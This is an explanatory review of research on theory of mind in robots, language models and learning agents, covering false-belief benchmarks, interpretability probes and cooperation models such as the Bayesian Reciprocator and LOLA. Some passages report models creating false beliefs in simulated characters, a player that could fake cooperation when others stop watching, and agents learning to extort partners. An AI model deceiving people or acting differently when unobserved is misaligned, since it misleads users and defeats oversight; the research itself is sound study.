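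BIPaCK again did better, but it had built-in knowledge and accurate descriptions of each scene. It sometimes wrongly predicted that an agent would walk round a low wall instead of jumping over it, because its estimate of the effort needed to jump was wrong.

Neither benchmark includes false beliefs, and a high score on either is not evidence that a machine will cooperate better or learn norms faster. In this case, research on child development gave machine builders good tests, but it has not been shown to make machines better at interacting with people.

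### Robots that grow up in stages

Robot builders have tried to reproduce the order in which children's abilities appear. In his 2001 doctoral thesis at MIT, Brian Scassellati combined two modular theories of development in a humanoid robot called Cog. Alan Leslie had proposed separate mechanisms for understanding physical objects, goals and beliefs. Simon Baron-Cohen had proposed detectors for intentions and eye direction, which feed a mechanism for sharing attention and, later, one for understanding mental states.

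Scassellati built the lower levels in a robot called Cog, which tracked moving objects and used simple physical rules to decide whether each was animate. An object that changed direction with nothing pushing it, for example, counted as animate. Cog also found faces, estimated which way a head was turned and attended to what the person was facing. Scassellati compared individual parts with human performance and had the whole system mimic movements it observed. Cog did not attribute beliefs to anyone, so the project could not show that the early abilities make belief attribution easier to learn.

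Researchers later repeated particular child experiments with robots. In 2011 Kimberly Vanderbilt and colleagues found that three-year-olds took advice about a hidden sticker from helpful and deceptive adults alike, while five-year-olds had learned to distrust the deceivers. In 2019 Samuele Vinanzi and colleagues reproduced these results in a humanoid robot by giving it a memory of past encounters and a probabilistic model of each person who advised it. Judging whom to trust is useful for a robot that works with strangers. But a running count of how often each person's advice was right could achieve much the same without representing anyone's intentions, so the match with children is weak evidence of a theory of mind.

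A curriculum could go further by teaching a machine about goals before beliefs. A fair test would compare that machine with an identical one given the same examples in random order, but such comparisons seem scarce. In computer vision, *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025) offers some encouragement. It argues that concepts infants acquire early can help networks learn, although the possible benefit is in interpreting scenes rather than understanding false beliefs.

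### Does a language model learn in the child's order?

An order may also appear without anyone planning it. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, tested saved copies of language models from successive points in their training. They used 192 short stories. In one example, David leaves wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is either watching or away. The models then completed a sentence about where David would look or what he thought. The researchers also tested whether the models could track the facts of the story, such as where the wine ended up, which they call situation modelling.

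In the most successful model, Olmo 2 with 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights), accuracy about the wine's location improved earlier than accuracy about false beliefs, and generally stayed higher. Success with false beliefs came late in training and required both a large model and a lot of text. A Pythia model of similar size, trained on about 0.3 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) instead of 5 trillion, did not succeed.

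This resembles the child's order only in a broad sense. Children also follow simple stories before they pass false-belief tasks, but answering a false-belief question requires knowing the facts of the story, so almost any learner would probably master the facts first. Rivière and colleagues did not test the more informative part of the children's sequence, in which they come to understand differing desires, then ignorance, then false belief. The model was also trained on far more text than a person encounters in a lifetime.

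Its errors make the resemblance look weaker still. The table shows the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy, averaged over the main stage of training.

| | "David goes to get the wine from the…" | "David thinks the wine is in the…" |
|---|---|---|
| David did not see the move | 30% | 68% |
| David saw the move | 78% | 50% |

With the first wording, the model usually chose the wine's real location, much as a three-year-old does. By the end of this stage, it answered slightly better than chance when David had missed the move, and later fine-tuning improved it further. When the question used the word "thinks", the model chose the old location more often, even when David had seen the wine move. It made the same mistake about Marta, who had moved the wine herself. It also tended to name Marta when asked who had put the wine in the garage, although the difference between what she and David know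 depends on who did what.

Some children who have just begun to pass false-belief tasks also fail questions about true beliefs. In 2017 Nese Oktay-Gür and Hannes Rakoczy attributed this to the oddness of asking what someone thinks when the answer is obvious. A similar explanation might apply to the model, since writers often use "thinks" when a belief may be wrong. If so, the model has learned something about how people use the word, and it can answer questions about David correctly without keeping track of what he saw.

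Larger current models may develop differently from Olmo 2, which dates from 2024, but Rivière and colleagues could study only models whose developers publish copies saved during training. Another approach is to make the training itself more childlike. *BabyReasoningBench* (2026) adapts classic developmental experiments for "baby" language models, which learn from sources such as conversations between children and their carers. Researchers could train two such models on different conversations, for instance with and without talk about what people think, an experiment that would be unethical to run on children.

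## Do large language models track what others believe, and do they act on it?

Large language models usually answer correctly when asked directly what a character in a short story knows. They are less reliable at using that information, for instance to predict what the character will do next. In tests from 2026 that require models to act on what others know or believe, some models failed almost every task, while GPT-5 beat human participants on one test. Researchers have also found mechanisms inside some open-weight models that track characters' beliefs. Researchers disagree about whether any of this amounts to a theory of mind.

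### Popcorn in a chocolate bag

In February 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that recent language models could pass false-belief tasks. In one of his stories, Sam finds a bag she has never seen before. It is full of popcorn, but the label says "chocolate" and she cannot see inside. A model that takes account of what Sam knows should predict that she expects chocolate. The version Kosinski published in 2024 used 40 tasks. To solve a task, a model also had to answer correctly when the character knew the truth and when the label and contents were swapped. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children in earlier studies, while OpenAI's previous models solved at most 20%.

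Another psychologist, Tomer Ullman, replied within weeks by making small changes to the stories. He made the bag transparent, so that Sam could see the popcorn, and GPT-3.5 still answered that she believed it held chocolate. The model made the same mistake when Sam could not read the label, and when she had filled the bag herself. Ullman argued that a few failures like these should count for more than a high average score.

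In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues compared models with 1,907 people on a wider range of tests. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on false beliefs and hints, but worse at recognising a faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without realising it. Follow-up questions suggested that GPT-4 could infer that the speaker probably didn't know, but did not commit to that answer. Llama 2, a model from Meta, scored higher than people on the faux pas test, but probably only because it tended to answer that the speaker didn't know, whatever the story.

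### How much can a model learn from patterns in text?

A model trained to predict text might learn to answer false-belief questions from regularities in how people write. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026), researchers examined 41 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The models read 192 passages in which someone moves an object while its owner is either present or absent. Each passage ended with an unfinished sentence such as "John looks for the book in the…", and the researchers calculated

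log odds = log P(old location) − log P(new location)

from the probabilities that the model gave to the two possible next words. If a model takes account of what John saw, its log odds should be higher when he was absent.

This was reliably true of 14 of the 41 models. The most accurate, a version of Olmo 2 with 13 billion parameters, was right 74.5% of the time, but the models averaged 56.4%, little better than guessing. The 613 people in an earlier experiment with the same passages were right 82.7% of the time. Larger models tended to do better, by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters.

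Trott and colleagues then asked whether the models' probabilities could fully explain the human answers. For all 41 models, knowing whether John had seen the move improved predictions of people's answers, even after accounting for the model's log odds for each passage. The regularities these models have learned therefore account for only part of what people do. The largest of the 41 are probably much smaller than leading commercial models, though, and a larger model might account for more.

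Text patterns may be enough to explain a smaller effect. People were more likely to attribute a false belief when the last sentence described where John "thinks" the book is rather than where he looks for it. Rivière and colleagues found the same bias in Olmo 2, and the bias was no stronger in people than in many models.

Commercial models' scores on question-answering tests depend heavily on how researchers run the tests. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 11,117 multiple-choice questions from nine existing tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, from 2026, averaged 70.9%, and a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 averaged 71.6%. These averages are weak evidence that models learned nothing about minds in those three years, because the same model's score can differ greatly between studies. On SimpleToM, one of the nine tests, GPT-3.5 scored 55.2% in this study but only 24.4% when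 SimpleToM's designers tested it on a different selection of questions.

### Knowing that Mary doesn't know

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) was designed to test separately whether a model knows what someone believes and whether it uses that knowledge. In one of its 1,147 stories, a can of crisps in a supermarket has gone mouldy inside, and Mary picks it up and walks to the till. The model must say whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report them, and whether paying would be reasonable. Every story has the same three kinds of question, and guessing would score 50% on each. Language models drafted the stories, and the researchers kept only those that three human checkers approved in every respect.

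| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was that reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

A score as low as 15.3% comes from a consistent mistake rather than guessing. GPT-4o usually judged Mary's purchase unreasonable, which it would be if she knew about the mould. Gu and colleagues report that people are more consistent across the three questions.

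Asking a model to reason step by step did not reliably help. In another story, Emily has hidden a venomous snake in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o reasoned carefully about the danger and concluded that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control, though he could not have known about the snake.

Showing a model its own answer to the awareness question helped more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on actions and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgments. The model could evidently draw the right conclusions from Mary's ignorance once the prompt mentioned it. GPT-4o improved to 82.8% on actions but only to 42.2% on judgments, so a reminder was not enough for every model.

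The awareness and judgment scores need some caution because the correct answers never vary. The main character is always unaware of the problem, so the answer about awareness is always no, and the action in the judgment question is always reasonable. A model that tends to answer no would do well on awareness and badly on judgment without considering the character. Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, a very small model, scored 91.8% on awareness but only 22.1% on actions. The question about actions offers two specific choices, so a tendency to answer no cannot explain the errors there. That makes it better evidence of a gap between inferring a mental state and using it.

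### Changing what someone believes

A model can also show that it understands beliefs by causing others to hold them. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) in effect gave models the part of Anne, who moves the chocolate, instead of asking them about Sally. The models could not persuade the characters by talking, only by moving people and objects around a building or changing an object's properties, such as a laptop's charge.

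Suppose the goal is for Olivia to be in the cafeteria and believe the laptop is in the break room when it is in reception. One solution is to put Olivia and the laptop in the break room, send her to the cafeteria, and only then move the laptop to reception. Some goals required recursive theory of mind, such as making one person believe that another believes something. Others combined up to three such goals.

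Of the 600 tasks, 440 required at least one false belief. For each task, the researchers also wrote a story in which the goal comes about and asked the models what its characters believed. A model passed this version only if it answered every question correctly. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model or group completed, calculated from the published results.

| | Create only true beliefs | Create a false belief | Answer questions about such false beliefs |
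|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 80% | 77% |
| People | 89% | 55% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64% | 48% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 77% | 36% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 34% | 84% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 88% | 0.2% | 10% |

Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, did as well as people at creating true beliefs but created a false one in only 1 of 440 attempts. Characters come to believe the truth by being in the room, so a model can often succeed without tracking what anyone has seen. To create a false belief, it has to make sure a character misses something.

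Gemini 2.5 Pro and the two larger Claude models were much better at answering questions about false beliefs than at creating false beliefs. GPT-5 was about equally good at both, and it completed 74 tasks whose questions it had failed. The gap between stating what others believe and acting on it therefore varies between models.

GPT-5 was also the only model to beat the human participants, but the comparison is rough. People did unexpectedly poorly in a pilot with a text version like the models', so for the main study the researchers gave 40 people recruited online a picture of the rooms in which they could drag people and objects. The researchers also excluded anyone who failed either of two practice tasks. Slater and colleagues add that people with more expertise or motivation might do better. The models' scores varied more than the human scores between settings such as a hotel and a military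 base, which may mean that the models rely more on associations between words.

The researchers supplied all the goals, so these results do not show whether a model would choose to deceive anyone. The skill could help an assistant keep a colleague informed or mislead her.

### Choosing the same word as a stranger

In the task above, one model directs characters who do whatever it tells them. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, tested whether two copies of a model could coordinate when neither controlled the other. In one game, the instructions make one copy a tailor and the other a surgeon. Both see the words "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches" in random order, and they win if they pick the same word without communicating. They need a Schelling point, a choice that stands out to both players. Which word stands out depends on what each player knows.

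| Who knows the other's profession | Expected word | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Both players | Stitches | Both professions use them |
| Only the tailor | Scalpel | The surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring, so the tailor should choose the surgeon's word |
| Neither player | Bicycle | It is the only word that does not depend on a profession |

Each player also learns from the instructions what the other knows. Fourteen models each played 90 games, covering ten pairs of professions. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word in nearly every game when at least one player knew the other's profession. When only one player knew, most other models succeeded in about 20–30% of games. Two players choosing at random would both pick the expected word about 6% of the time.

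Most of these failures came from the player who knew more. The tailor's instructions said that the surgeon did not know who the tailor was, but the tailor still chose "fabric" or "stitches". Models did even worse when neither player knew the other's profession. In that case, most models succeeded in 10–30% of games if the prompt told them to think about what the other player knew, and almost never without that advice. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled without it. In some failed games, the model described both players' knowledge correctly in its written reasoning but still chose the wrong word.

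Rocca and colleagues call this a pilot study. It has no human baseline, and nobody has shown that two people would settle on "bicycle". Apart from Gemini 3.1 Pro and a lighter Gemini model, the models had at most 31 billion parameters, so the results are little evidence about other companies' best models. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the professions and word lists, which may have given it an advantage in guessing the expected word.

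### One message and a locked kitchen

The hardest of these tests, *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026), adds conversation and a physical setting. It places teams of agents, usually three, in a simulated house. Each agent has private information, may enter only some of the rooms and can send only a few messages.

In one task, an agent knows that a picture frame belongs in cabinet 43 but may not enter the kitchen, where the cabinet is. It can send one message and should tell a partner at once, but it spent 15 turns on other jobs. A second agent guessed that the frame belonged in cabinet 40 and asked a third to put it there. The first agent's correction arrived when the episode was nearly over.

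To complete a task, a team must get the objects into the right places. The researchers accepted a task only if agents could complete it when everyone had all the information. This made it less likely that a team would fail just because it could not find or carry the objects. At the end of a task, the researchers also asked each agent what another agent would report about a fact, such as whether the fridge was open.

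Juneja and colleagues created a standard and a hard set of tasks. The table shows average results over three attempts for the four models with complete runs.

| Model | Standard tasks completed | Belief questions on standard tasks | Hard tasks completed | Belief questions on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
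| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |

None of the seven models tested completed any hard task on all three attempts, although they averaged 45.0% on the belief questions. Comparing these results exaggerates the gap, because the first requires three successes in a row, while the second is an average over single attempts. An agent with a 5% chance of success on each attempt would succeed three times in a row in only about one of every 8,000 sets of three attempts. On single attempts, the models completed 5.2% of the hard tasks on average, still far below 45.0%.

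On the standard tasks, there was no consistent gap between answering questions about beliefs and completing tasks. Both Gemini models were better at completing tasks, and GPT-5.4 did equally well at both. A program produced the hard tasks, working mostly from examples that earlier models had failed to complete. This selection favours tasks in which agents answer well but act badly, so the hard set shows that such tasks exist, but not that they are typical.

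Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failures and attributed 37 to problems in coordinating what the agents knew. For example, agents withheld facts a partner needed or asked a partner to work in a room it could not enter. The researchers report no human baseline, so it is unclear how well three people with the same few messages would do.

GPT-5's success at planting false beliefs doesn't contradict GPT-5.4's poor results in the house, because the tasks differ. In Slater and colleagues' test, a single planner knows everything and the characters obey it. In the house, each agent has to use incomplete information to work out what its partners don't know, then choose which facts to send in its few messages.

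### Finding beliefs inside a model

Researchers who have a model's weights can check whether it stores what each character in a story believes. In 2024 Wentao Zhu and colleagues did this with two models of about seven billion parameters. They used probes, simple classifiers trained to read information from the activity inside a network. From the same activity, the probes could recover both whether a character believed a statement and whether it was actually true, two answers that differ in a false-belief story.

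A probe may pick up information that the model never uses. Zhu and colleagues therefore altered the models' activity along the directions the probes had found, and the models' performance on false-belief questions changed substantially. This is much better evidence than the probes alone, because it shows that something in those directions influences the answers. Matteo Bortoletto and colleagues found, also in 2024, that what probes can recover depends on the wording of the prompt, so the representations may be fragile.

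In 2025 Nikhil Prakash and colleagues worked out part of the mechanism in a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. When asked what Bob believes is in the bottle, the model finds the answer in several steps:

1. While reading, it gives each character, object and drink an internal marker for the order in which it appeared. Bob is the first character, for example, and beer is the first drink.
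2. It stores the markers for Bob, the bottle and the beer together, at the point in the text where the beer is mentioned.
3. When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, it looks back for the place where their markers occur together and retrieves the marker for the drink.
4. It uses this marker to look back once more and retrieve the word "beer".

Prakash and colleagues call each such retrieval a "lookback". If the story adds that Bob can see what Carla does, the model creates another marker that links the two characters. It uses this marker to take Carla's actions into account when it answers a question about Bob. The researchers tested their account by copying activity from one story into the model while it processed another, and the answers changed as the account predicted.

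The mechanism has a definite structure, but it is an implicit model of other minds because nobody built or labelled a part of the network for beliefs. It may not amount to a general concept of belief. In the basic story, the model only has to retrieve what Bob himself did, which is as much a record of events as of beliefs. The version where Bob watches Carla is more demanding because the answer depends on what he could see. It is also unclear whether the same lookbacks occur when the question is what Bob will do. If they occur mainly when a question mentions his beliefs, that could help explain why reminding a model of Mary's ignorance improves its predictions.

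### What does passing a test mean?

Jennifer Hu, Felix Sosa and Tomer Ullman argued in 2025 that much of the dispute comes from an unstated disagreement about the goal. Some researchers want to know whether a model behaves as people do on these tests, while others want to know whether it reaches its answers by the same kind of computation. A model that passes by recognising a familiar type of story could satisfy the first group but not the second. Hu and colleagues also point out that many tests measure other abilities along with theory of mind, so some scores would be hard to interpret even if researchers agreed on the goal.

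Matthew Riemer and colleagues make a more practical objection in their position paper *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*. They distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do or to state what they believe, from functional theory of mind, the ability to respond sensibly to those predictions. Tests for people can often ignore the difference, because we assume that someone who expects an opponent to play rock will play paper. When Riemer and colleagues had language models play simple repeated games against partners with very simple strategies, some models predicted their partners well but often did not choose the action that would have earned them the most. A high score on a question-answering test is therefore weak evidence that a model will adapt to the person it is working with.

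One reply is that acting well requires other skills, so an agent that wastes its only message may know what its partner lacks but be bad at planning. Bloom and German made the same point about three-year-olds who fail the false-belief task. Juneja and colleagues partly address this objection by checking that agents can complete each task when they share all the information, but sharing everything removes the need to plan messages as well as the need to track what others know.

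People do not always use what they know about other minds either. In a 2003 experiment by Boaz Keysar and colleagues, adults hid an object in a bag and then followed instructions from someone who did not know about it. Many still took an instruction to refer to the hidden object at least once. Failing to use a belief therefore does not prove that someone has no theory of mind. Such lapses are a reason to collect human baselines on tests of action, and two of the three tests described above have none.

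Models' failures on Ullman's altered stories have a similar defence. Zhiqiang Pi and colleagues studied the transparent bag in 2024 and concluded that models often failed because they did not infer that someone looking at the bag would recognise what was inside. This is a failure of common sense about seeing, and the models may still understand belief. But seeing is one of the main ways people learn things, so a model that makes this mistake will often be wrong about what they believe.

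Success at acting can be misleading too, because a model could achieve many of Slater and colleagues' goals by always showing the person the object in one place, sending her away, and then moving it. They acknowledge that shortcuts might explain their results. Researchers could investigate this by checking for lookbacks, or something similar, while a model is planning what Olivia will see. Outside researchers cannot do this for GPT-5, the model that performed best, because OpenAI has not released its weights.

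## Does modelling other minds make agents cooperate?

Modelling other minds helps agents cooperate if they already have some reason to. In simulated populations, agents that infer what others value, and help those who share their values, outcompete selfish agents and agents that follow simple rules such as tit-for-tat. But an agent can use its model of a partner to exploit them, and two agents can fail to coordinate because of how each models the other. It is also hard to tell from an agent's success in a game whether it modelled the other players.

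### An agent that helps its own kind

Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, designed an agent called the Bayesian Reciprocator. It values its own payoff, and it values another agent's payoff to the extent that it believes the other has the same values:

*U*ᵢ = *R*ᵢ + Σⱼ *R*ⱼ · *B*ᵢⱼ(*U* = *U*ᵢ)

Here *R*ᵢ is agent *i*'s own payoff, *R*ⱼ is the payoff of another agent *j*, and *B*ᵢⱼ(*U* = *U*ᵢ) is the probability *i* assigns to *j* having the same utility function as *i*. The sum is over all other agents. Agent *i* values *j*'s payoff as much as its own if it is certain that *j* is also a Reciprocator, and ignores *j*'s payoff if it is certain that *j* is not.

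In the Give-Keep game, Bob can pay 1 to give Alice 3, or keep his money. If *B* is his probability that she is a Reciprocator, giving is worth −1 + 3*B* to him and keeping is worth 0, so he gives whenever *B* is above 1/3. Reciprocators start with *B* at 0.5 for a stranger, which makes giving worth 0.5, so Bob makes the first gift.

Alice might instead be Selfish, valuing only her own payoff, or an Altruist, who values everyone's payoff equally. Bob gives each of these a prior of 0.25. When Alice acts, he updates his beliefs by inverse planning:

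new *B*(*U*) ∝ P(action | *U*, what Alice believes about Bob) × old *B*(*U*)

All the agents sometimes take an action they did not intend. If the error rate is ε and there are *n* options, the model gives the best action for a utility function a probability of 1 − ε, and each other action ε/*n*. With an error rate of 0.025 and two options, these probabilities are 0.975 and 0.0125.

Suppose Alice moves first and keeps her money. A Reciprocator or an Altruist would do this only by mistake, so Bob's probability that she is a Reciprocator drops from 0.5 to

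0.5 × 0.0125 / (0.5 × 0.0125 + 0.25 × 0.0125 + 0.25 × 0.975) ≈ 0.02

Giving is now worth −0.93 to Bob, so he keeps his money too. The table applies the same calculation to other openings.

| What Bob has seen | Reciprocator | Selfish | Altruist | Does Bob give next? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Alice keeps, unprovoked | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.01 | No |
| Alice gives first | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.33 | Yes |
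| Alice keeps after Bob kept | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Alice gives after Bob kept | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.96 | No |

In the last row, Bob gives Alice nothing because she has been generous to someone who refused her. Her generosity shows that she is an Altruist, and Bob, as a Reciprocator, values only other Reciprocators. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues therefore call their agent a "parochial cooperator".

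### Why did she refuse?

Alice's refusal lowers Bob's estimate to 0.02 if it is unprovoked and raises it to 0.66 if he refused her first. To tell the two cases apart, Bob has to consider what Alice believed about him, because a Reciprocator who thinks he is selfish will refuse him, just as a selfish person would. This is recursive theory of mind, because Bob is modelling Alice's model of him.

Recursion also lets two Reciprocators recover from an accident. Suppose Bob keeps his money by mistake and Alice, now fairly sure that he is selfish, keeps hers. Bob understands why she refused, so he gives on his next turn. A selfish player would almost never do that, so Alice's probability that he is a Reciprocator returns from 0.02 to 0.5, and she then gives as well. Tit-for-tat players cooperate first and then copy each other's last move, so two of them would go on refusing each other until one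 made another mistake.

Agents that model other minds need somewhere to stop, because what Alice believes about Bob depends on what she thinks he believes about her, and so on without end. Earlier programs stopped after a fixed number of steps, but according to Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, this produces unstable beliefs, and the number of models grows exponentially with the number of steps.

Their own solution relies on common knowledge. If Alice and Bob both saw an interaction, and each takes for granted that the other saw it, Bob can assume that Alice believes what an outsider would believe after seeing everything he and Alice have both seen. Alice makes the same assumption about Bob. They then share one set of beliefs about each other, so neither needs nested models of what the other believes.

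This takes more computation when different people see different things, because the agent needs a separate set of beliefs for every group that has witnessed something together. If everyone sees everything, one set is enough. In the worst case, *N* players require 2ᴺ sets, or 1,024 for ten players. Using one set for a whole group can also be wrong, since people sometimes only think they saw the same thing.

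A simpler way to recognise a justified refusal is to use reputations. In 2006 Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa described eight rules for assigning good and bad reputations that can sustain cooperation. Under all eight, refusing to help someone with a bad reputation does not damage one's own. An agent can apply such a rule by looking up two labels, without considering what anybody believes. But everyone has to use the same rule and largely agree on the labels, and the labels do not include how strong the evidence is.

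### The evolutionary contest

To find out whether Reciprocators would spread, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated populations of ten players, each with one of three types: Reciprocator, Selfish or Altruist. A program, the Game Generator, produced a new game for every interaction, varying the options, costs and benefits. One player at a time then copied another player's type, favouring types that had earned more, or very occasionally switched type at random. The researchers calculated how common each type would be in the long run.

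They first tested *direct reciprocity*, in which people help those who have helped them. Each pair played in private, with an error rate of 0.025. Selfish players were the most common type when a pair played only one or two rounds, and Reciprocators were the most common with three or more. With nine rounds, Reciprocators beat Selfish players as long as the error rate was below 0.3. Errors slow learning, so Reciprocators need longer games to win when the error rate is higher.

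*Indirect reciprocity* means helping those who have helped others. To test it, the researchers never let a pair meet twice, but let other players watch. Reciprocators became the most common type once a large enough share of interactions was public. Watching also made it easier to distinguish Reciprocators from Altruists, because only Altruists help players who are known to be selfish.

In these public games, cooperation persisted at action error rates above 0.2, but Selfish players took over once the observation error rate reached about 0.075. If Alice acts by mistake, everyone sees the same mistake and can allow for it. But if Bob misperceives what she did, his beliefs will differ from the other observers', and he will assume they share his. He may then refuse to help her for a reason nobody else can see, and they will think he is selfish.

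The tests against established strategies used the repeated prisoner's dilemma and populations of 100. The rivals included:

- unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors
- tit-for-tat and a more generous version of it
- win-stay-lose-shift, which repeats a move that worked and changes one that didn't
- Forgiver, which punishes a defection once and then cooperates again
- a strategy that extorts a larger share from its partner.

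Without Reciprocators, cooperation won only when games were long, errors were rare and the benefit of cooperating was large compared with what the cooperator gave up. Otherwise, unconditional defectors dominated. The winning cooperative strategy was win-stay-lose-shift when players moved at the same time and Forgiver when they took turns. When Reciprocators were included, they became the most common type under nearly all the conditions tested, in both versions of the game. They sustained cooperation at error rates two to three times higher than the 0.1 at which the other cooperative strategies broke down.

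Most of those strategies use only the previous round, whereas a Reciprocator accumulates evidence. It will dismiss a single refusal as a probable slip if it comes after a long series of gifts, but will take the same refusal seriously from someone it has just met.

### How much of the victory is due to theory of mind?

In simulations, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues show that an agent with this utility function and this way of forming beliefs can outcompete the alternatives. They present their results as a measure of how much theory of mind helps cooperation, but it is less clear how much of the agent's success comes from modelling minds.

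The Reciprocator starts with a list of every type of player in the contest, so each player's true type is always among its hypotheses. People rarely have such a list. A Reciprocator that met someone with unfamiliar values, such as a person who helps only relatives, would have to classify them as one of the types it knew. The researchers suggest that future agents could learn the list instead of being given it.

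The rivals also have different goals from the Reciprocator. Selfish players value only their own payoff, Altruists value everyone's, and strategies like tit-for-tat follow a rule. None of them combines selfish aims with the Reciprocator's ability to infer other players' values. Selfish players choose whatever maximizes their payoff in the current game, so they never give to build a reputation. A selfish player that planned ahead and had a good model of its partners might give until the last round and then stop.

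The researchers argue that no player can fake being a Reciprocator without behaving like one. This is a good reply while the game continues, because a player that makes the sacrifices that cooperation requires is cooperating, whatever its motives. The reply is weaker if a player can tell when the others have stopped watching.

A fairer test would vary the two features separately, by including selfish players that model minds and players that reward cooperation using only a running score of how often each player has helped, without inferring beliefs. If the score-keeping players did nearly as well as the Reciprocators, the Reciprocators' values and memory would explain most of their victory. The score-keeping players would probably do worse after a justified refusal, because the score would count it against the player who refused.

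### Shaping how others learn

The Reciprocator's designers gave it an incentive to consider others. Agents that learn only from their own rewards lack this incentive and tend to end up defecting. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) argued that this happens partly because each agent treats the other as a fixed part of its surroundings, even though the other is also learning. Their method, LOLA, has an agent take the other's learning into account.

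In their repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent's policy is a list of five probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. If θ¹ and θ² are the two agents' lists, and *V*¹ is the total reward the first agent can expect, an ordinary learner adjusts θ¹ to increase

*V*¹(θ¹, θ²)

A LOLA agent instead adjusts θ¹ to increase

*V*¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), where Δθ² = η · ∂*V*²/∂θ²

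Δθ² is the small step the second agent is about to take to improve its own reward, and η is the size of that step. The direction of the step depends on θ¹, so the first agent can choose a policy partly for what it will teach the second. For example, if the first agent answers defection with defection, the second can increase its reward by cooperating more.

The table gives the average reward per round after training. Mutual cooperation pays −1 each and mutual defection −2.

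| First agent | Second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA | Ordinary | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| LOLA | Second-order LOLA | −1.14 | −1.17 |

Two LOLA agents usually learned something close to tit-for-tat. A LOLA agent paired with an ordinary learner took more than an equal share, but the ordinary learner still did better than it would have with another ordinary learner. The second-order agent was designed to exploit a partner using LOLA, and both ended up worse off than two plain LOLA agents. *COLA* (2022) describes a related flaw in LOLA, whose agents it calls "arrogant" because they assume they can shape others without having to adapt to being shaped.

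LOLA models how another agent learns rather than what it believes or wants. It also works best with direct access to the other agent's policy, which people never have with one another. In a game where two agents collect coloured coins and harm each other by taking the other's colour, LOLA agents with this access took their own colour about 80% of the time. This fell to about 60% when they had to estimate each other's policies from behaviour. Ordinary learners took coins regardless of colour.

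Agents can also learn to shape each other without a built-in formula. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks that came to cooperate in 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against simple players with randomly chosen policies. Nobody told the agent which kind it was facing, so it had to work this out during the game and adapt.

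Weis and colleagues traced how this happened. An agent that adapts to its partner within a game can be extorted, because the partner can make cooperation the agent's better response and still defect often enough to take the larger share. When the researchers froze one adaptive agent and trained a second against it, the second learned to extort the first. When they paired two such extorters, each pushed the other towards cooperation until both cooperated.

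In another version, the researchers told each agent at the start whom it was playing, including the exact policy of any simple player. These agents ended up defecting, as did agents that trained only against other learners. Knowing more about a partner reduced cooperation because the agents no longer had to learn during the game and could not be influenced in the same way. The cooperation depended on agents being open to pressure from each other rather than on how accurately they knew each other.

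In 2019, Natasha Jaques and colleagues gave agents a bonus for actions that changed what other agents did. To calculate it, an agent used a learned model of the others' behaviour to compare their likely responses to its actual action with their likely responses to the alternatives. In two games where individual greed harms the group, groups with these bonuses earned more in total than groups without them. One agent learned to move only when it was going after apples, so others could treat its movement as a sign of apples nearby.

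Influencing others doesn't always help them, since blocking someone's path also changes what they do. The bonus probably helped because giving the others useful information was an effective way to influence them in these games. The bonus also required agents only to predict the others' actions, so they could receive it without representing what the others believed.

### Language models that guess at strategies

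Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, built an agent around OpenAI's model GPT-4 that writes down guesses about other players, such as "this player always defects". It uses each guess to predict the player's next move and gives the guess a score *V*, which changes after each prediction:

new *V* = old *V* + 0.3 × (*r* − old *V*)

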